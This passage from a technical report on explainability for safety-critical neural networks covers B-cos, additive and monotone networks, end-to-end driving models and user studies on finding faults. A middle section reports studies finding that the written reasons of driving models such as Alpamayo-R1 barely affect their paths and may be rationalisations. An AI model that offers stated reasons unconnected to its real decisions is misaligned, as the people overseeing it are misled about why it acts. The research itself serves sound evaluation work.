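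The developer therefore has to state which of the detector's outputs an explanation refers to. A heat map for one box's pedestrian score doesn't explain the box's position, and SMIRK has a separate requirement to locate pedestrians within 50 cm. A missed pedestrian is harder to explain because no box remains. An engineer can choose the discarded candidate box that overlaps the person best and investigate what kept its score low. The developer should set the rule for this choice in advance, since neighbouring candidates can have different heat maps.

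Combining sensors raises a similar problem. If one network receives both camera and radar data, integrated gradients needs a baseline for each, and how the attribution is split between the two sensors depends on how the developer defines "no image" and "no radar signal". The sensors may also be redundant, like the head and the legs in the Shapley example. An assessor who wants to know whether the car would still brake with a dirty lens should ask for a test without the camera, whatever the attributions are.

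A design that combines the sensors late is easier to check because each sensor has its own network and score, and a simple final step combines the scores. SMIRK separates the sensors more by giving the radar and the camera network different jobs and connecting them with ordinary code. If it fails to brake, engineers can use a log of the time to collision and the pedestrian score to tell which part to investigate. But neither part can use faint clues from the other sensor.

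Recurrent networks have a memory, h, which they update with each new input:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A recurrent network's output at time t can depend on every frame since the network started. With one heat map per frame, explaining a single output after ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second would take 300 heat maps. Gradients may also shrink as they pass back through earlier steps. If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, only about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. The heat map for that frame would be almost blank, which correctly shows the effect of tiny changes to the frame but may hide the effect of a large one.

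Memory also affects accident investigation. An investigator can reproduce one output of a network without memory from a single input. For a recurrent network, the recorder must also store either the memory h or all the inputs since the start.

### Networks that reduce to one multiplication

An ordinary ReLU network comes close to explaining itself. Once it is clear which ReLUs pass their sums on for a given image and which output zero, the rest is multiplication and addition, and the whole network reduces to

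f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) points out that W(x) is the gradient. The gradient therefore describes the computation exactly, except for b(x), which comes from the offsets in the layers. But b(x) can be large. In tests of small networks that kept their offsets, some types of layer produced a b(x) that accounted for most of the gap in score between the top two classes. W(x) also usually looks like noise to a person.

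Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the neuron to solve both problems. A B-cos neuron has no offset. It scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the usual weighted sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input:

output = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

With B = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2, a neuron's output is weaker when its weights point in a different direction from the input. For x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and ŵ = (1, 0), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as x, the output is 5, the maximum for this input. Training for high scores on the right class therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that identify the class.

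For a given input, the cosine is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input a by a table of weights that depends on a. The layers then combine into one table:

f(x) = W̃ₙ(aₙ) · … · W̃₂(a₂) · W̃₁(x) · x = W(x)x

Suppose the first layer has two neurons, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B = 2. For x = (3, 4), the cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, and the outputs are 1.8 and 3.2. A second-layer neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a weighted sum of 3.64 and a cosine of 0.991, and their product is its output, 3.61. Multiplying the effective weights of the two layers gives W(x) = (0.357, 0.634). The inputs therefore contribute 0.357 · 3 = 1.07 and 0.634 · 4 = 2.54, which add up to the output without needing a baseline.

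A black pixel normally has the value 0, so it could not contribute anything, like the black coat in the contrast detector. Böhle and colleagues avoid this by describing each pixel with six numbers: the red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of them.

The contributions are exact, but they don't show what would happen if an input changed. For the single neuron with ŵ = (1, 0), the second input contributes 0, yet lowering it from 4 to 0 raises the cosine from 0.6 to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. As with other attributions, the developer still has to edit images and run the network to measure such effects.

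The main drawbacks of these explanations are lower accuracy and more computing time. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that ordinary and B-cos versions classify correctly. For the last column, Arya and colleagues took the ordinary trained network, removed its offsets, set B to 2 and continued training.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos, trained from scratch | Ordinary, then converted |
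|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, improved training | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Largest vision transformer | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

Converting an ordinary network to a B-cos network usually reduces accuracy only slightly, and five of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than their originals. However, the improved ResNet-50, the most accurate of the originals, lost 3.6 points. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* likewise reports a loss of 5 points for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent design with carefully tuned training. A developer who compares a B-cos network only with an older ordinary network will therefore underestimate the loss in accuracy.

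Böhle and colleagues also found that the 2022 version took up to 60% longer to train and run, though they expected better software to reduce the extra time.

The gain in readability is clearer. In a test of an 18-layer ResNet on images made of nine photographs, 88% of the converted network's positive contributions fell on the right photograph, compared with 21% for the ordinary network. The figure was 47% if the engineers kept the offsets, and a uniform map would score 11%. The test measures whether the maps point to the right place and assumes that the network judges each photograph separately.

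Even an exact map can be hard to read. Some B-cos networks learned to use the edges of the image to raise the scores of all classes, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. Their maps correctly highlighted the edges, which would puzzle an assessor, and preventing this required changing the training objective. In transformers, these maps are incomplete because the numbers that encode each patch's position contribute to the score but don't belong to any pixel.

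In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found a grid pattern in their explanation maps because some layers skipped every second position as they reduced the image. The grid was part of the network's computation, so they had to change the network instead of cleaning up the maps. They replaced these layers with versions that filter the signal before reducing the image.

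On a test for pneumonia with one architecture, the ordinary network was right in 81% of cases and detected 45% of the patients with pneumonia. The altered B-cos networks detected about 80% of these patients but were right in 79% of cases, so they must also have raised more false alarms. With another architecture, filtering made the maps cleaner, but they still matched the disease poorly, as their overlap with the marked areas of disease rose from about 5% to 10%.

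### Additive and monotone networks

B-cos networks give a local explanation of each output. An additive network gives a global one, because it handles each input feature separately and adds up the results:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Agarwal and colleagues built such networks in 2021, using a small neural network for each fᵢ. An engineer can plot each fᵢ as a curve, and the curves together are the complete model. For the ventilator network's 25 features, a doctor could check 25 curves.

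In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, without neural networks, to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of its terms lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma. These patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals gave them more intensive care, but a system that sent them home on that basis could have killed them. Because the model was additive, the researchers could see the term and remove it. Other models trained on the same data could have learned the same pattern without showing it.

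On tables of data, additive models are often nearly as accurate as less readable ones. They are useless for raw pixels, however. To detect an edge, a network has to notice that two neighbouring pixels differ. But for any additive function of two pixels,

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0)

so its average score is the same with and without an edge. Engineers can add terms for pairs of features, but an object depends on thousands of pixels at once. Additive networks are more practical as the last stage of a vision system, where they can combine a few named concepts.

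A monotone network guarantees the direction of an effect. Suppose a braking function must never command less braking because the car is approaching an obstacle faster. The developer can guarantee this by allowing no negative weights on any path from the closing speed to the output and using only activation functions that never decrease. Each layer then preserves the order of its inputs, so the guarantee holds for every input without needing a verifier to check it. It also still holds when the weights and intermediate values are rounded, since rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

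With ReLUs, non-negative weights allow only curves that stay straight or get steeper. Braking demand has to level off at full braking, so the developer needs other activation functions, such as ones that flatten out at both ends. The constraint can also lower accuracy if the assumed direction of an input's effect is wrong for part of the operational design domain. No useful version of the constraint exists for pixels, because a brighter pixel can be evidence for a pedestrian in one image and against one in another.

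### Should developers have to use interpretable models?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. She reasons that a separate explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

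Cynthia Rudin disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 pieces of information. If many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require developers to report how well an interpretable model performs.

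Rudin's argument that interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes is weaker for some safety applications. In the ventilator study, the network clearly outperformed logistic regression, which shows that simple models aren't always good enough. This doesn't refute Rudin, because the study didn't report results for an additive network, which might have closed the gap. For images, her examples include prototype networks, which can lose accuracy and can hide a reliance on JPEG artefacts.

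Her argument about fidelity applies mainly to explanations that imitate a model. A proved explanation is partial but correct within its limits. A B-cos map is exact, though it can mislead someone who reads it as a prediction. Lipton had already noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that "interpretable" has several meanings, and that a linear model with very many features may be harder to understand than a small neural network.

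Others disagree with Rudin that interpretability should take priority. London argued in 2019 that doctors have long prescribed drugs such as aspirin without knowing how they worked, and that careful evidence of accuracy matters more than interpretability.

Rudin's weaker proposal would suit safety assessors well because it replaces a general dispute about accuracy with a measurement. A developer who chose an ordinary detector would have to train an interpretable version on the same data and report the difference in accuracy. If the interpretable version missed 3.3% of pedestrians instead of 3.2%, the assessor could ask why the developer hadn't used it. If it missed 8%, the explanation wouldn't justify the additional missed pedestrians. Developers already have some reason to make this comparison, since Bezzecchi and colleagues name a more interpretable architecture as one way to meet EASA's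 explainability requirements.

### Separate modules or one network

The structure of the whole system can affect explanations more than the type of network does. In a modular system, perception produces a list of objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path. An end-to-end system trains one network, or several connected networks, to turn camera images directly into a path.

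In a modular system, an assessor can compare each intermediate result with ground truth. If a self-driving car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the list of detected objects shows whether the perception module missed her or the planner failed to respond. Each module can have its own requirement and error rate, and engineers can write the planner as ordinary code. The list doesn't explain how the perception network detected a pedestrian, but assessors can investigate that within the perception module alone.

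*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) argues for end-to-end driving. Engineers no longer have to design the interfaces between modules by hand, and they can train the whole system for its final purpose. Interfaces also lose information. A planner that receives only "pedestrian, 30 m, walking" can't react to her looking at her phone, while an end-to-end network might.

Some end-to-end driving systems also display the objects they have detected. This display is evidence of why the system chose a path only if the planner uses the list of detected objects. If the planner takes its input from earlier layers instead, the path could fail to account for a pedestrian whom the display shows correctly. If the planner does receive the list, an engineer can test whether it uses the pedestrian's entry by deleting that entry and checking whether the path changes.

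### Driving models that write their reasons

Since 2025, several driving models have produced a written reason with each manoeuvre. In Alpamayo-R1, a language model receives images from several cameras and data on the car's recent motion. It writes a short text that connects a decision with its cause, for instance that the car should stop for a pedestrian on the crossing. A second network then generates the path by calculating the car's position at 64 points over roughly the next six seconds.

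NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. It also reports that further training, which rewarded the model when its stated reasons matched its actions, raised their consistency by 37%. These results don't show that the car acts for the stated reasons. The reasons and the path may agree because both depend on the same images.

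*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a path network that has access to everything the language model has stored, including the images and the text. The network can therefore calculate a good path from the images without using the text. In a concept bottleneck, by contrast, the output has to pass through the named concepts. A developer could give the path network only the text, but a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" doesn't contain the geometry needed to steer. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that in some other models the path doesn't depend explicitly on the text, so the text may be a rationalisation.

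Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models: Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They kept the images the same and edited the text, for instance by replacing a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the road was clear. Any change of wording might disturb a network, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

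Δ = D(path with changed meaning, original path) − D(path with paraphrase, original path)

Here D is the distance between two paths. Changing the meaning had a small effect on the path compared with blanking out the cameras, and this held across models and data sets.

Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect that is small by comparison isn't necessarily negligible. A car that sees a pedestrian should stop even if it receives the text "the road is clear". Ignoring false text is good for safety, but it means the text doesn't control the car's path. The text could still reliably indicate the true cause, as a driver's honest account can, even if it isn't part of that cause.

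To test this, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in the text from the camera images, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. If a parked truck was the reason for moving left, both the text and the path should change when the truck is removed. They prepared 425 such cases for three of the models. From both experiments, they concluded that the written reasons are only weakly connected with the driving.

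The paper describes the version of Alpamayo-R1 used in its tests as lacking the further training that NVIDIA credits with the gain in consistency. But Alpamayo-1.5 had such training, so the training alone is unlikely to make the text faithful.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding more directly by asking 13 models 7,285 questions about what was influencing the car in real traffic scenes. For example, a green light may be the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian on the kerb may become relevant, and a parked van may be irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. The ten driving models also had to plan paths for altered scenes, and those that answered more questions correctly didn't plan better paths. This lack of correlation is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from only ten models and the correct paths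 were synthetic, but it agrees with the other results.

A developer shouldn't use these texts in a safety case as evidence that the network relies on the right features without repeating the tests on the actual product. The texts can still be useful for searching recordings, for instance to find every scene where the text mentions a pedestrian but the model didn't slow down.

### From the trained network to the product

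Some explanations that work in the laboratory are impossible on the product's hardware. Engineers often quantise a network to save memory and time, which means rounding its numbers to coarse steps. With steps of 0.01, for example, weights of 0.031 and 0.034 both become 0.03. Rounding turns smooth functions into step functions, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Many inference programs also leave out the backward pass, because a product that doesn't learn would need it only for explanations. Some merge several layers into one operation, so the grids that Grad-CAM needs may no longer be accessible.

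A developer can instead calculate the explanations on the trained network and argue that they also apply to the inference model. The argument needs evidence, since two networks can agree on nearly every output and have different gradients. In objective LM-06, EASA already asks applicants to show that the conversion doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues say engineers following the draft standard ED-324 can assess how closely the implemented model matches the trained one only after integrating it into the wider system. They would have to compare explanations at that stage too.

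The safer choice is an explanation that the forward pass already produces. Class activation maps, prototype similarities and concept values qualify if the engineers make the relevant layer an output. B-cos maps don't, although they are built into the architecture, because Böhle and colleagues calculate them with a backward pass.

Time is the other constraint. At 30 frames a second, the system has 33 milliseconds to produce each output and its explanation. The table is based on assumed times of 10 milliseconds for a forward pass and 30 milliseconds for a forward and backward pass together, with passes run one at a time.

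| Method | Work per image | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation map, prototypes or concepts | The forward pass already needed for the output | 10 ms |
| Gradient or Grad-CAM | One forward and one backward pass | 30 ms |
| Covering 100 blocks in turn | 100 forward passes | 1 second |
| SmoothGrad with 50 copies | 50 forward and backward passes | 1.5 seconds |
| Integrated gradients with 300 steps | 300 forward and backward passes | 9 seconds |
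| Hiding random areas 5,000 times | 5,000 forward passes | 50 seconds |

Only the first two rows fit within the time limit. Running passes in parallel would help, but a chip in a car or an aircraft may have little spare capacity. If a B-cos network took 60% longer, the 30 milliseconds would become 48, which would leave enough time to produce its output but not its map.

Written reasons also take a lot of computing time. According to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), generating text takes 78.5% of the running time of the ten-billion-parameter Alpamayo-R1. NVIDIA reports 99 milliseconds per decision in road tests, or about ten decisions a second.

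The time limit applies only to explanations needed while the system is running. An assessor, or an investigator with a recording of the inputs, can wait 50 seconds for a map. A developer can therefore use fast, built-in values to warn the operator and slower methods for the safety case.

| Architecture | Explanations it makes available | What remains unexplained | Available without gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
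| Convolutional network with global average pooling | Class activation map that adds up to the score | How the network computed the last grids; details smaller than a cell | Yes |
| Other convolutional network | Grad-CAM and other saliency maps | Whether the map is faithful | Only by covering parts of the image |
| Vision transformer | Attention weights, rollout, relevance maps for a class | What the attended patches contributed, unless the method includes it | Attention weights and rollout only |
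| Detector | A map for each score or box coordinate | Missed objects, unless the developer chooses a discarded candidate | Only by covering parts of the image |
| Network with memory | A map for each past frame | Early frames whose gradients have faded | Only by changing past inputs |
| B-cos network | Exact contributions of each pixel, apart from position codes in transformers | What happens if a pixel changes | No |
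| Additive network | One curve per feature, which together are the whole model | Whether a curve reflects a cause | Yes |
| Monotone network | Guaranteed direction of an effect for all inputs | The size of the effect | Yes |
| Prototype network or concept bottleneck | Similarities to training images, or named values | How the network computed them | Yes |
| Separate perception and planning | Object list that an assessor can compare with the truth | How perception found the objects | Yes |
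| End-to-end driving network | Saliency maps for the path | Whether a mistake began in perception or planning | Only by editing the input |
| End-to-end network with written reasons | A sentence for each manoeuvre | Whether the car acted for that reason | Yes |

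## Do explanations help people find faults in a network?

A faithful explanation is of little use if the reader doesn't notice the fault. Researchers have studied whether explanations help people find faults by interviewing certification experts, planting faults in networks for people to find, and asking lay people and doctors to accept or reject a network's outputs.

### What certification experts expect

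*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts in explainable AI and certification, held from January to March 2024. The interviews covered whether explanations help with debugging in practice, whether certification schemes could include them, and what good and bad experiences people had had with them.

The interviewees had successfully used explanations to find errors in existing systems, check during development whether a model was plausible, and understand their data better. Many used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they knew the criticisms of it and doubted its reliability. In most cases, explanation methods were not yet part of standard development, partly because they seemed to add too little value to justify the cost.

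The interviewees saw little potential for explanations to assure that a system is safe. Fresz and colleagues reason that certification relies on comprehensive and correct information, and expect explanations to be at most a useful addition. This makes sense, because a heat map that exposes a bug one time in five can still save a developer work, but an assessor needs to know how often the map looks normal when there is a fault.

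Some standards already come close to requiring people to judge a network by its explanations. Fresz and colleagues point out that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data rather than artefacts, and that developers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion. Someone would then have to decide from the explanations whether the model relies on artefacts.

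Fresz and colleagues collected only opinions and did not ask anyone to find a fault. Their 15 interviews can show what reasons experts give, but not how common each opinion is. They recruited the interviewees from their own professional networks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Even if the 15 had been chosen at random, agreement among 12 of them would be compatible with anything from about 52% to 96% of all experts sharing the view. The researchers gave six interviewees their highest rating for certification expertise, but withheld further details to protect anonymity, so readers can't tell how many had approved or rejected a component.

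### Faults that explanations exposed

Engineers call a model that relies on an unintended cue a "Clever Hans". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the term to Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's facial expressions. He could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

In the best-known example from image recognition, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019) compared a deep network with an older type of image classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did well on the test images. The researchers then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. For horse photographs, the network's maps marked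 the horse and rider, while the older classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of these photographs had a tag naming their source.

The researchers then edited the images to test this. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

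The network also had a fault. It accepted only square images, so software padded the others at the edges. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise them. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. They later found it with SpRAy, a tool that calculates heat maps for a large set of images and groups similar ones for a person to examine. For the older classifier, SpRAy sorted the horse images into four groups: horse and rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

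The padding case should make assessors cautious, because specialists had looked at the maps and missed the fault. Grouping the maps helps, but a rare fault may affect too few images to form a visible group.

In medical imaging, one of PIP-Net's prototypes similarly exposed a spurious feature, coloured stickers in skin photographs. These cases show that explanations can reveal faults, but not how often they do, because researchers are more likely to publish a striking discovery than heat maps that revealed nothing.

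### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Confirming a suspected fault is much easier than discovering an unknown one. If the SMIRK team suspects that helmets trigger the anomaly detector, it knows which images to examine and what to remove from them.

An engineer who doesn't already suspect a fault doesn't know which images to select. They will find the fault only if it occurs in one of the images they happen to examine, the explanation marks it, and they notice the mark and realise that it indicates a fault.

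The first step depends largely on how common the fault is. Ten random horse photographs have an 89% chance of including at least one with a tag, but 100 random images have less than a 10% chance of including a feature that appears in one image in 1,000.

The third and fourth steps depend on what the feature looks like. A tag is easy to recognise. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may leave only a slight difference in contrast across the whole image, and a heat map of that difference might look like a map of the bone.

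### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can measure how well people find faults by building a faulty network on purpose. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The network then distinguished empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tried marked the background, so a person looking at the explanations could have seen evidence of the fault.

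They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling networks that recognise dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the network's outputs and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. For a sound network, the median rating was 4 with gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a network that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3.

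Most testers said the faulty network's maps did not mark the part of the image they expected, yet some recommended the network. They more firmly rejected networks with other faults, such as wrong training labels, but mainly because the outputs were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of task may have encouraged judging by outputs, since people who know dogs can check the answers without using the maps. All the testers saw maps, so the experiment can't show how they would have rated the networks without them.

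The 2022 experiment filled this gap. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups that the network might rely on a spurious feature. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the most influential training examples or no explanation. The table gives their median ratings on the same scale.

| Explanation | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning |
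|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from this that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know what to look for. The ratings support a slightly milder conclusion. Without a warning, every type of explanation lowered the median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, or undecided, and an undecided tester might at least ask for more tests. But people who saw influential training examples were just as undecided about the sound network, so those examples did not help them distinguish the faulty network from the sound one.

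The researchers also compared the explanations by computer, using X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the feature to images it had assigned to other classes changed its output to the class with the planted feature more than 85% of the time. The attribution methods could mark the tag and the stripes if the engineer chose images that contained them. They did poorly on the blur, as did TCAV, even when the researchers used it to test for the blur directly.

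False alarms were another problem. On the dog photographs, the researchers compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. With plain gradients, the faulty network's maps scored 0.71 and the sound network's scored 0.76, so an assessor who saw the tag highlighted would have had no reason to think that only one of the networks relied on it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown spurious features, and proposes a score for comparing explanation methods on this task. Such a score can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but not whether people will notice it.

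Developers might do better with a short list of concepts than with thousands of maps. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious, so that the developer could remove them. Six sessions are too few to establish how reliably people do this, and the students knew they were looking for spurious concepts.

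### Can people tell right outputs from wrong ones?

Operators, unlike developers, have to decide whether to trust a single output, usually without knowing the right answer. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE*, with 19 studies of 50 online workers each. Most of the images were of birds, which few people can identify by species, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

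In one task, participants saw a single output with its explanation and judged whether the output was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible outputs and tried to pick the right one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the results for birds. The last column covers images that the network had classified correctly. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and its heat maps show that evidence.

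| Explanation | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Right output picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong outputs with every method. On images that the network had misclassified, they picked the right answer from four options only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

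Such judgements would help an operator very little. Suppose that 5% of a network's outputs are wrong, and that an operator accepts right and wrong outputs at the rates for Grad-CAM. The operator would reject about 28% of all outputs, and only about 6% of the rejected ones would be wrong, compared with the 5% the operator would expect without seeing any explanation.

The participants still valued the explanations. For a high-risk use such as driving, they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were, on average, 10.9 percentage points more accurate. A developer therefore can't treat operators' liking for an explanation as evidence that it helps them.

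HIVE probably understates what a trained person could do. Participants spent an average of 7 to 14 minutes on a study, and the researchers simplified the prototype explanations because people in pilot tests found the full versions overwhelming. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and relied on fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and that such ratings are unreliable. HIVE also had no group without explanations, so it doesn't prove that the explanations caused people to accept wrong outputs.

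### Doctors with a biased network

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw a network's predictions with explanations, and a comparison group of 231 saw the predictions alone. Each clinician assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The first two cases came without a prediction, the next six came with one, and the last came with advice from a fictitious colleague. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), three of each clinician's cases came with predictions from a deliberately biased network.

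One biased network predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanation was a heat map over the chest X-ray, and for the biased networks it marked areas unrelated to the disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives low bone density in older patients as an example.

On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points.

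| Network | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased networks. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious explanations and ignore the predictions, but the heat maps had "seemingly no effect" on clinicians' over-reliance on the networks. One likely reason is that a heat map marks only a location, so clinicians had to work out that a mark on the bones meant the network was estimating the patient's age.

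The trial took place online with written cases, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients. It still shows that medical expertise is not enough to read an explanation correctly.

Other medical studies also suggest that heat maps add little to a good prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a network's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heat maps, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

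*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants received only correct advice. An explanation that makes people trust a network more will improve their accuracy whenever the network is right. To show that an operator can tell when to distrust an output, the developer needs results from cases where the network is wrong.

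### How far the results apply to an assessor

Unlike the people in these experiments, a trained assessor usually knows the right answer for a test image and doesn't have to infer from a heat map whether the output is correct. HIVE and the clinician trial are therefore poor guides to an assessor's performance. Their results matter more when the assessor judges a safety case that relies on a driver, pilot or doctor to catch the network's errors.

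The planted-fault experiments come closer to an assessor's work, because participants judged a whole network. But participants could only look at explanations, while an assessor with access to the model can remove a tag or a background from an image and run the network again. This should eliminate many false alarms and settle most suspicions. It helps less with unknown faults, because the assessor has to suspect something before deciding what to remove. Lapuschkin and colleagues had the expertise, the time and full access to the network, and they still needed software to find the blue padding. The developer may also choose which explanations the assessor sees.

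Developers and assessors could measure whether explanations help people find faults before relying on them. The developer would train 20 copies of the detector, plant a different spurious feature in each of ten, and give the assessor the explanations without revealing which copies were faulty. An assessor who guessed would classify 15 or more copies correctly only about 2% of the time. A second assessor should do the same task with only the outputs, to show whether the explanations made a difference.

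A third assessor could receive shuffled explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which doctors received a network's recommended dose with randomly recombined reasons, unaware that the reasons were false. If this assessor did as well as the one with real explanations, the real explanations would not have helped. The developer can plant only faults that someone has thought of, so the planted features should include faint ones, such as a slight blur or a change of camera, as well as obvious tags.

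## Can a deep-learning component be approved without explaining the network?

Since people often miss faults that an explanation shows them, a developer might prefer to leave explanations out and put the effort into testing. The argument is that a component harms people only through what it does. If SMIRK's detector finds pedestrians reliably in every condition it will meet, not knowing how it does so makes nobody less safe. A convincing heat map would not protect anyone from a detector that misses pedestrians. On this view, an assessor should ask for test results, proofs about the outputs, monitors that catch errors in operation, and a system design that prevents errors from causing accidents.

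The FAA, the US aviation authority, has proposed a framework called Overarching Properties that fits this view. Tambon and colleagues describe it as an alternative to DO-178C that might suit machine learning better. The developer shows that the intended behaviour is correctly and completely defined, that the component behaves this way under foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in the implementation has no unacceptable effect on safety. None of these properties explicitly requires an explanation of the network. But showing the last one is close to showing that no hidden behaviour remains, which is hard by any method. Tambon and colleagues add that the framework is difficult to enforce because it has no clear checklist.

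### The case from medicine

The best-known philosophical defence of unexplained systems comes from medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, discusses the demand that a system justify its advice from a causal model and the principles of the field, as older expert systems were meant to. Medicine often has no such model. Doctors can't always say why a treatment works, and London writes that they commonly make "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions. *"Just" accuracy?* summarises his position as the view that empirically confirmed accuracy matters most. By this reasoning, a hospital that accepts a drug because of trial results should accept a network on the same basis.

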